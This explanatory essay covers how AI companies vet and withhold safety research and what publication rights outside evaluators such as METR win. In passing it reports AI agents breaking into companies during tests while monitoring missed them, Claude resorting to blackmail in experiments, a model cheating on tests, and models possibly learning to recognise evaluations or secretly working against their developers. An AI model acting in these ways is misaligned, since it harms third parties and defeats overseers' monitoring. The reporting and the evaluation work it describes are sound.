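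Even a perfect record of what everyone works on would not establish why they work on it. Company researchers can examine the inside of the most capable models, so it makes sense for them to study alignment. Several of the universities have medical schools, so they can more easily study AI in medicine. Economists would call this comparative advantage, meaning that each group does the work it is relatively best placed to do. It would lead the groups to work on different topics even if no manager ever interfered.

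However, comparative advantage doesn't explain well why there is so little company research on products in use. Companies have records of how millions of people use their chatbots, while outsiders have only fragments, so companies should dominate this area if each group studied what it was best placed to study. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies avoid this research because the findings could lead to lawsuits or hurt sales. This seems plausible to me, but companies may also be doing the research and keeping it private. They have also published some work that reflects poorly on their products, including Anthropic's research on chatbots that flatter their users.

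Researchers' own beliefs may also explain why companies focus on alignment. Strauss and colleagues argue that both commercial pressure and concern about human extinction have drawn companies towards it. People with this concern may choose company jobs because they want to work on powerful models. A manager doesn't have to direct them to alignment if they would have chosen it anyway.

The same uncertainty affects research on collaborations. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studied AI papers with public code and found that teams with both company and university authors tended towards the companies' research questions. The companies may have steered these teams, or the university authors may have joined because they were already interested in those questions.

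### What a company researcher gets in return

Researchers inside a company can get data that most outsiders can't. Strauss and colleagues list records of users' conversations, safety incident reports and the data used to shape a model's behaviour. If Mara worked at a university, she could still show that the chatbot failed in 38 of 98 trials. As an employee, she might also be able to find out whether real users had tried the trick, and then help engineers build a filter against it. The filter could protect hospitals even if the company never let her publish the paper.

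Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on the technical work companies do to make AI systems safe. He runs one of these teams, so he has an obvious reason to think well of them, but he has also seen how hard it is to get a change into a model.

Outsiders can still influence a company's agenda. When Wiblin asked which external research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah chose Redwood Research's work on "AI control", which means using monitoring and other safeguards to prevent harm even if a model has bad aims. DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's researchers provided a way to evaluate how well that monitoring works. Shah now expects DeepMind to rely mainly on arguments based on AI control when it makes the case that Gemini is safe from misalignment in the medium term.

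## How companies review safety papers before publication

Researchers at companies usually need permission to publish their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't appear to have made their full review procedures public. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked emails, internal web pages seen by journalists, and former employees. These sources leave little doubt that a company can stop a paper, but they give conflicting accounts of how often this happens and why.

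### From draft to release

Mara's paper about the chatbot and the hospital might need approval from five reviewers. Her manager decides whether the work is good enough to publish under the company's name. A lawyer looks for trade secrets and for sentences that might be quoted in a lawsuit. A security specialist worries about the twelve prompts, a product manager worries about what competitors could learn, and the communications office worries about press coverage.

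The reviewers' requests can conflict. If the security specialist removes the prompts, the manager may object that nobody can check the result. If Mara then describes her trials in more detail to make up for this, the product manager may complain that she is telling competitors how the company tests its models. The paper could spend months in review even though nobody has refused it.

Google asked some researchers to consult lawyers and publicists before starting work, and Google DeepMind reportedly required several approvals before publication. A former OpenAI manager complained that the company reviewed its publications from too many angles.

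### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described the review, using internal communications and interviews with researchers. Google asked its scientists to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Because this consultation came before the research, those teams had some influence over what the scientists studied as well as over the finished paper.

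Another edition of the same report, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), lists many more subjects. Some are politically sensitive, such as China, Iran, Israel and religion. Others relate closely to Google's business, including location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's services. A study of whether a Google product treated some users unfairly would have triggered the extra review because of its topic alone.

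Google justified its reviews to staff by warning on an internal page, quoted by the reporters Dave and Dastin, that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. This is plausible. For example, a paper on guessing people's political views from photographs could help a repressive government even if its authors only wanted to measure accuracy. But Google listed ethical problems alongside damage to its own reputation, so an author whose paper met objections might not know which of the two had prompted them.

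A senior Google manager also intervened shortly before the publication of a study on content recommendation, telling its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Google declined to comment. Calculating what share of papers received such requests would require knowing how many went through the process.

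Changes of tone are hard to detect after publication. If Mara had agreed to replace "fails" with "may underperform", her readers would have had no reason to suspect the change.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-documented refusal happened at Google a few months after the new review began. Timnit Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team. With four Google colleagues and some outside collaborators, she wrote a paper on the problems of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed her account of what followed and the reply from Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research.

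According to Dean, the authors shared the paper one day before their deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. Someone approved it and the authors submitted it to a conference before the reviewers responded. A group from several departments then examined it and decided it fell below Google's standard.

Gebru says she told the public relations and policy teams about the project before she wrote anything, and sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. In two months, those teams only asked her for updates. She then got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting, where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November, which fell in a holiday week.

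These accounts may be compatible, since the formal submission could have been late even if the public relations staff had known about the project for months.

Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reports that Gebru's paper entered internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day. Staff activists published a letter saying that most reviews at Google took place right before the deadline and 41% after it. If their data are right, breaking the two-week rule was far too common to explain why executives stopped this paper. The activists were on Gebru's side, though, and the rule still applied even if many people broke it.

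Dean also objected on scientific grounds. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. Journal reviewers often make objections like these, and authors usually respond by adding citations and a paragraph or two. Gebru says she was already working on a revision plan when the order came. Dean didn't explain in his email why a revision wouldn't have been enough. He may have thought the paper was one-sided in a way that a few citations couldn't fix.

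Gebru tried to appeal. She asked who had objected and whether she could discuss the problems with them, but her manager could only read to her from a confidential document. She wrote a detailed response, but by her account the executives ignored it and repeated the order. Scientific journals don't usually name their reviewers either, but they send the author written comments, and an editor reads the author's reply.

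Gebru then set conditions for staying at Google, including being told the names of everyone Dean had consulted. Dean refused and said he accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Dean later put his email online, which let outsiders compare the two versions (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

Google also faced a backlash for stopping the paper. Some computer scientists began refusing to review its submissions to AI conferences, which rely on volunteer reviewers, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). At the time, Google contributed more papers to these conferences than any other organisation.

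Google promised changes to its review process in 2021. Gebru's complaints suggest that authors would want to receive objections in writing and have time to answer them before anyone makes a decision. In 2025, scientists at DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, described a review process that had become stricter.

### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who said that stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals among the new rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI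 talent*, describes the embargoed papers as strategically sensitive work on generative AI.

Three of the former scientists said DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. The first concern would apply to a paper on a training method that makes Gemini faster, and the second to a paper reporting a safety test that Gemini fails, which would embarrass Google.

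A six-month embargo protects Google's lead on the training method. It also delays publication of the failed test, and Google may have replaced the model by then.

DeepMind also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company can therefore withhold a safety finding that reveals no fault of its own. A desire to make Google look good would not easily explain this decision by itself. DeepMind's managers may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing weaknesses in DeepMind's models, or they may have thought it irresponsible to publish an attack on a system that millions of people use.

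DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Its reply and the scientists' account could both be true, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still delay the ones its managers find awkward.

The Next Web, Sherwood News and the other outlets all repeated the Financial Times report, so the evidence is still the word of seven people. The seven give no figure for how many papers DeepMind delayed or how many of those concerned safety. Strauss and colleagues measured a fall in DeepMind's output, which fits the scientists' account but doesn't confirm it.

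Some critics probably overstated the effect of the new rules. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another project like AlphaFold so readily under them. But AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind may not consider such work strategic. Her worry makes more sense for safety research on chatbots, because almost every result is about a company's product.

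Companies can also delay the safety reports that accompany their models. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments because its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers could complain because they knew to expect the report, as they would not with a blocked research paper.

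### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported a dispute at OpenAI over research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. This research creates the same difficulty for a reviewer as safety research in the narrow sense, because an honest result may make the company's product look harmful.

Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that four sources told WIRED OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing such results, and that at least two members of the economic research team had left because of this. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. In his parting message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Landymore changes this phrase to "propaganda arm", which is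 considerably harsher.

Neither Landymore nor eWeek identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked. The claim is about a general change in what the company was willing to publish, so it is harder to prove or disprove than a claim about one paper.

After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI both studies AI and puts it into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the results.

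This is a good reason for OpenAI to do more than publish, but not for it to publish less. Suppose one of its economists finds that companies have stopped hiring junior accountants because of AI. OpenAI can't fix that alone, so if she has to wait for a solution, she may never publish. An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI had similarly complained earlier in 2025 that it was much harder to publish work about a problem without also publishing a solution.

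The team had also moved within the company. It was part of AGI Readiness, a group led by Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board. When Brundage left in October 2024, the team was placed under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is known for his skill at limiting political damage. Nothing in these accounts shows that he changed a paper, but economists with unfavorable findings now worked under an executive who looks after the company's public image.

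OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the work covered disruptions as well as benefits. He and WIRED's sources could both be right, because the company could have expanded its research while publishing a smaller share of the studies with bad news.

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that reviewers looked at OpenAI's outputs from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. eWeek and Landymore both quote this complaint but leave out how he qualified it. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies himself, and had other reasons for leaving. He also still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. These qualifications make his complaint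 more convincing, because he was hardly looking for reasons to attack the company.

The clearest change in 2026 concerns outside researchers. In June, OpenAI opened an Economic Research Exchange, which it said would produce "credible, independent evidence" on the economic effects of AI (OpenAI, 2026). Each project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. By August, OpenAI had listed 14 projects, most of them by university economists.

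In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) promised researchers independence in study design and analysis, but they have to coordinate publication with the company to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A reviewer can usually show that a number is wrong or that a table identifies a customer, but "appropriate context" is much vaguer. If a paper found that AI had eliminated 5,000 jobs, a reviewer could ask for a sentence about the jobs it had created, or could keep asking for more context until the losses looked trivial.

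OpenAI didn't specify whether it could refuse publication or only comment, and it described all the terms as preliminary. It required only one written output, which could be a memo, so a project might meet the requirement without producing anything for the public. However, it also invited proposals about which jobs AI is displacing and who isn't benefiting from it, which suggests that it wasn't looking only for good news.

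### What safety staff say at OpenAI and Anthropic

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for just over a year (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). After leaving, he wrote that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. He added that the company hadn't published most of this work and should do more to release it.

In *What are the best blogs that follow the Long Content philosophy?*, a page that collects several unrelated discussions, Rauno asked why companies leave so much safety research unpublished. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had published most of its research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and that he had never met resistance to publishing it. Someone who had apparently worked with him answered that they had met resistance on several projects.

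The employee then changed his mind about his colleagues' experiences. Based on what people he trusted had told him, he thought there had probably been "a bunch of cases" in which OpenAI blocked someone, and that he had just been lucky. If a researcher can work at a company for years without noticing that colleagues have been refused, then the fact that nobody has stopped him is weak evidence about how the company treats others.

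He also thought incentives mattered more than refusals. In his view, OpenAI rewards people more for getting a safeguard into the product than for writing a paper, and he expected fewer promotions because he ignored this. If researchers decide not to write a paper because it would hurt their careers, there is nothing for a reviewer to block.

The evidence on Anthropic is more favourable but more limited. Two of its researchers, both apparently senior, spoke privately to an outside researcher, who published their remarks without naming them. One said in late 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said in 2025 that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's value against the effort of writing it.

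Both employees presumably had good reasons to speak well of their employer, and only one outsider reported what they said. Someone who asked only two people at OpenAI might also have happened to pick two who had been lucky. The remarks suggest that Anthropic has a culture of publishing, but they don't show what its rules are or whether a junior researcher would describe them the same way.

### Bad news that companies have published

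Companies do publish results that make them look bad. In August 2026, OpenAI released a report on how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the report showed that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off.

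But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, before OpenAI's report appeared. OpenAI could decide how much detail to give, but it could no longer keep the incident secret. Anthropic admitted in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Those companies might also have disclosed the hacks if Anthropic hadn't. By contrast, nobody outside Mara's company knows about her discovery.

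Publishing results from private experiments is therefore better evidence of openness. Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, though nobody could have forced the company to do so, because outsiders hadn't seen the experiments. It got a lot of hostile press coverage for this. Some safety researchers found the coverage unfair, since a competitor that had never run such tests, or had kept the results private, would have avoided it. Communications staff at any company can now point to that coverage as a warning when a researcher wants to publish something similar.

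Company staff have also co-written serious warnings about AI. In September 2026, a group led by Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, published a paper arguing that AI could soon speed up its own development and might trigger an "intelligence explosion". The co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark.

This is evidence against the idea that companies suppress all alarming research, but it is weak evidence of how they treat ordinary staff. A chief scientist and a co-founder have more influence over reviewers than a new employee does. The paper was about a future danger, not a fault in either company's product. Since Chan works elsewhere, a company that disliked the paper could have kept its own employee off the list of authors but probably couldn't have stopped the others from publishing.

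Chan doesn't think the companies are open enough. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters the day after the paper came out. He suspects that the safety evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the models.

### Reasons for withholding a finding

The case for secrecy is strongest for dangerous details such as Mara's twelve prompts. A criminal could copy them in a minute, while engineers might need weeks to build a defence. One participant in Rauno's discussion compared such material to malware samples, which a security company may share only with people it trusts.

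The argument doesn't apply to the failure rate Mara found, and it is weaker for the prompts once engineers have fixed the chatbot, unless the same trick works on other companies' models. If it does, Mara's company could warn its competitors privately, perhaps through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and publish after they had fixed their models.

A newer argument for withholding safety papers is that a company may train its next model on text from the internet, including papers about how researchers catch models behaving badly, and the model might then learn to recognise the tests. If this is a good reason to withhold a paper today, it will still be a good reason in ten years. Companies could use it to keep an entire field of research private, and outsiders would have trouble judging whether the danger was real.

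**Trade secrets.** Google published the Transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on it (Márquez, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). Unsurprisingly, Google's managers became more careful about publishing.

Safety research can be commercially valuable too. If a researcher finds a way to stop a model from cheating on programming tests, her company has a reason to keep the method secret, because customers would prefer a model that doesn't cheat. Secrecy would hurt the public, because other companies' models would go on cheating. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* makes a similar point about AI research in general, that companies now withhold work they might once have shared, which slows the spread of ideas.

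Many results probably stay unpublished because nobody has time to turn them into papers. A participant in Rauno's discussion said he finishes only about a third of the essays he has ideas for, even though he doesn't have to deal with hostile lawyers.

Part of the effort of publishing comes from the company's own review. If a researcher needs three weeks to write a paper and another ten to satisfy five reviewers, review accounts for most of the work. The company could truthfully tell outsiders that its researchers were too busy to publish, even though its review process was taking up their time. It could reduce the work by letting them post short, rough notes instead of polished papers.

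Few companies would admit to withholding a safety finding to protect their reputation, but there are reasonable arguments for caution. An early result may be wrong, and a correction rarely gets as much attention as the original headline. Lawyers may quote a preliminary number as if it proved harm. A company that had to publish every bad result might also run fewer tests, leaving some problems undiscovered.

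These are reasons to check a result carefully and explain it well, but they don't justify hiding it once it has passed the checks. Customers who rely on the chatbot can't protect themselves from a failure they don't know about, and governments may write rules without understanding the problem. Secrecy can also damage the reputation it was meant to protect, as Google found when outside scientists refused to review its papers.

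### What outsiders can tell apart

Each of these motives would lead a company to behave somewhat differently, so outsiders can sometimes rule one out.

| Reason | What the company would probably do | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details | Publish the finding without the method and warn other companies | It also removes failure rates or product names |
| Trade secrets | Hold back useful methods until competitors catch up | It releases the methods but keeps bad test results |
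| Cost of writing up | Publish few papers of any kind and allow rough notes | It stops a paper that the authors have finished |
| Reputation | Soften the wording or wait until a new model is out | It publishes equally bad results without outside pressure |

Gebru's case is the easiest to examine, because both sides explained themselves. The authors had already finished and submitted their paper, so Google can't have objected to the time and effort of writing it. Dean mentioned neither trade secrets nor dangerous details. That leaves the paper's quality, which was the reason Dean gave, and Google's reputation, which was the reason Gebru's supporters suspected. The emails aren't enough to determine which mattered more.

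DeepMind's six-month embargo looks more like a way to protect trade secrets than to withhold dangerous details, since a dangerous method doesn't become harmless on a fixed date. The claim that DeepMind held back evidence of Gemini's weaknesses suggests it was protecting its reputation, but that claim relies on accounts from former staff. The accounts of the dispute over economic research at OpenAI don't identify a blocked paper, so outsiders can't rule out any of the four reasons.

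A count of published papers can't show why a company withheld others. One company might finish 20 flattering studies of its products and 20 unflattering ones, then publish 15 of the flattering studies and only 5 of the unflattering ones, which would look like an attempt to protect its reputation. Another might finish 30 flattering studies and 10 unflattering ones, and publish half of each because its researchers are short of time. Both would have published 15 flattering papers and 5 unflattering ones, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart without a list of the unpublished studies.

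## What model-access agreements let outside researchers publish

The surest way for an outside researcher to learn what a company has left unpublished is to examine its private models or internal documents. In return for access, the company usually requires her to keep what she sees confidential. She may also have to show the company her report before she publishes it, and some agreements let the company forbid parts of it.

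Suppose Mara leaves her company and joins a nonprofit evaluator. She repeats her test on the public chatbot, which again fails in 38 of 98 trials, and she can publish that figure without anyone's approval. Her old employer then gives her access to an unreleased model with its safety filters switched off, and it fails in 80 of 98. The new figure matters more because it concerns the company's next product. But Mara obtained it through private access, so she may need the company's consent to publish it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that barred an evaluator from including confidential information in a report unless the company agreed.

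Refusing the agreement wouldn't help the public, because Mara would never have learned the second figure without it. But accepting it helps only if the company lets her publish or fixes the model.

### How METR's terms changed

METR often describes the terms it worked under, so outsiders can see some of the ways those terms have changed. It first tested company models, GPT-4 and Claude, in early 2023 under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. METR has since said that it did not audit either model or provide meaningful oversight.

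By August 2025, METR could publish a detailed report on OpenAI's GPT-5, but OpenAI reviewed the text first. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in an online comment. METR had removed some details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

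The checklist, which contained OpenAI's answers to METR's questions, is probably the most important item on that list. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Readers therefore had to take part of the evidence on trust, even if METR was right that the missing wording changed nothing.

METR's November 2025 report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives examples of such assurances. OpenAI told METR that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these statements and acknowledged that it had assumed they were true without verifying them, so readers could at least see which conclusions would be in doubt if OpenAI was mistaken. OpenAI's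 communications and legal teams had to approve this report too.

Anthropic offered a different kind of access in October 2025, when METR reviewed the company's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to point out wherever its conclusions depended on this private evidence.

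An evaluator who gets this kind of help can still publish criticism. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR's objections included the size of a survey sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The exercise examined the companies and was not tied to any model's release.

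METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies had approved the non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report. The companies got notice of this report but could not veto it, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

Under these terms, a company could remove facts that supported METR's verdict, but it could not change the verdict itself. For example, if METR concluded that a company's monitoring was weak because it missed 30 of 100 attacks, the company could withhold both numbers. METR could still call the monitoring weak, but readers would have less reason to believe it.

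METR says it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions because it needed good relationships with the companies. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, although customers, investors and governments might have found them especially useful.

### What readers can infer from a redaction statement

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR's judgment can infer that she would probably reach much the same conclusions if she saw the redacted passages.

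METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. It did not flag these removals because it judged them not important enough, so readers can't assume that the missing passages were dull. Another evaluator might have used a different threshold for flagging removals.

The statement also covers only what METR saw. Suppose a company has records of 50 incidents in which its AI agents misbehaved. It shows METR 40 and has METR remove five of those from the public report. If the five would not change METR's view of the risk, METR can truthfully state that nothing important is missing. Readers learn nothing about the ten incidents METR never saw.

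A company's absence from the report is even harder to interpret. METR let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. A missing company may also have refused to take part or never been invited.

Silent exit could also make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose METR repeats the exercise for several years and writes 20 private reports, ten favourable and ten unfavourable. If one company withdraws after a favourable report and five withdraw after unfavourable ones, nine favourable and five unfavourable reports remain. The unfavourable share falls from 50% to about 36%, even though METR has described every remaining case accurately.

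METR could make withdrawals visible by announcing the participants at the start, but some companies might then refuse to join. It let companies withdraw unannounced partly to maintain good relationships with them, and all its access was voluntary. METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The freedom METR gained in May did not extend to all its later work. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams again had to approve. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

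The published text included an unfavorable finding about OpenAI's model, which METR had caught cheating on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. But METR also noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. An informal understanding may work for years and then fail over a finding that threatens a major product launch, when the public would most need the evaluator's opinion.

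### What METR's staff may say

METR also restricts its own employees. Its confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels, from public to accessible only within a small internal group. An unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it may see its answers. They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean.

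New METR employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal information. If employees say "no" whenever they lack access and decline to answer whenever they have it, a listener will soon work out that declining means they have access.

For the same reason, staff should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability. A professor who uses only public models would be guessing about what companies keep private. But a METR employee may have tested an unreleased model the day before, so a journalist could reasonably treat the remark as inside information.

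These rules protect METR's access, but they also keep well-informed people out of some public arguments. Suppose a company's chief executive claims on television that no existing model can break into a hospital network, and a METR researcher has just watched an unreleased model do it. She can't correct him, though she can work on an official report, which METR may need the company's permission to publish in full.

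### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents involving AI agents, according to The Decoder. OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, investigate this incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

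OpenAI gave the outside researchers, who took no payment, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. But the researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't confirm what it said.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe what was missing. They also corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

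Some of those edits may have improved the report. A company's engineers are likely to notice when an outsider has misunderstood their system, and clearer wording helps all readers. But readers have no earlier draft to compare with the final text, so they can't tell whether a change of emphasis made a finding more accurate or just less embarrassing. METR and Redwood at least disclosed that they had made such changes.

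Lack of time may have limited the report more than the redactions did. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

### Promises of editorial independence

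The following month, the companies promised to let evaluators work inside their offices for longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these "embedded" evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed that the evaluators should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access".

OpenAI soon published principles for safety assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles would give companies time to fix problems before an evaluator published them. When a problem became public, a company could then say it had already fixed it.

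At least initially, the companies offered less in negotiations than they had promised. As of 5 October, both were still seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

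By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. It told Reuters that the report of its demands did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

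### What Anthropic agreed

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It could demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR could publicly question those redactions without revealing the concealed material. This is a stronger protection than a redaction statement because METR can tell readers if it thinks the company removed too much.

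METR had not commented on the agreement when Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* appeared, so these terms come from Anthropic. They also don't apply to everyone. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
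| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR has the third level, and SecureBio has the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterward.

There is a case for giving new evaluators less freedom at first, because they may misread the data or handle secrets carelessly, and Anthropic can't take a secret back once it is out. But it also gives them a reason to be agreeable. If SecureBio wants a higher level, it has to impress the company it is criticising. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and letting someone else decide whether an evaluator has met them.

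Anthropic had already chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for that work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with full editorial freedom may still write cautiously if a harsh report could lose its colleagues a contract.

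### What OpenAI agreed

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and allowing time for responsible disclosure before publication. Depending on the project, evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

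Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models during training. Its work is mainly for those researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

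Much of the criticism concerned what the evaluators could see and whom they could talk to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

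If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Suppose Mara still works for the company that blocked her paper, and an evaluator arrives under similar rules. She could tell the evaluator about the hospital trick only after the evaluator had told the company that she wanted to talk, so she might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

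Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

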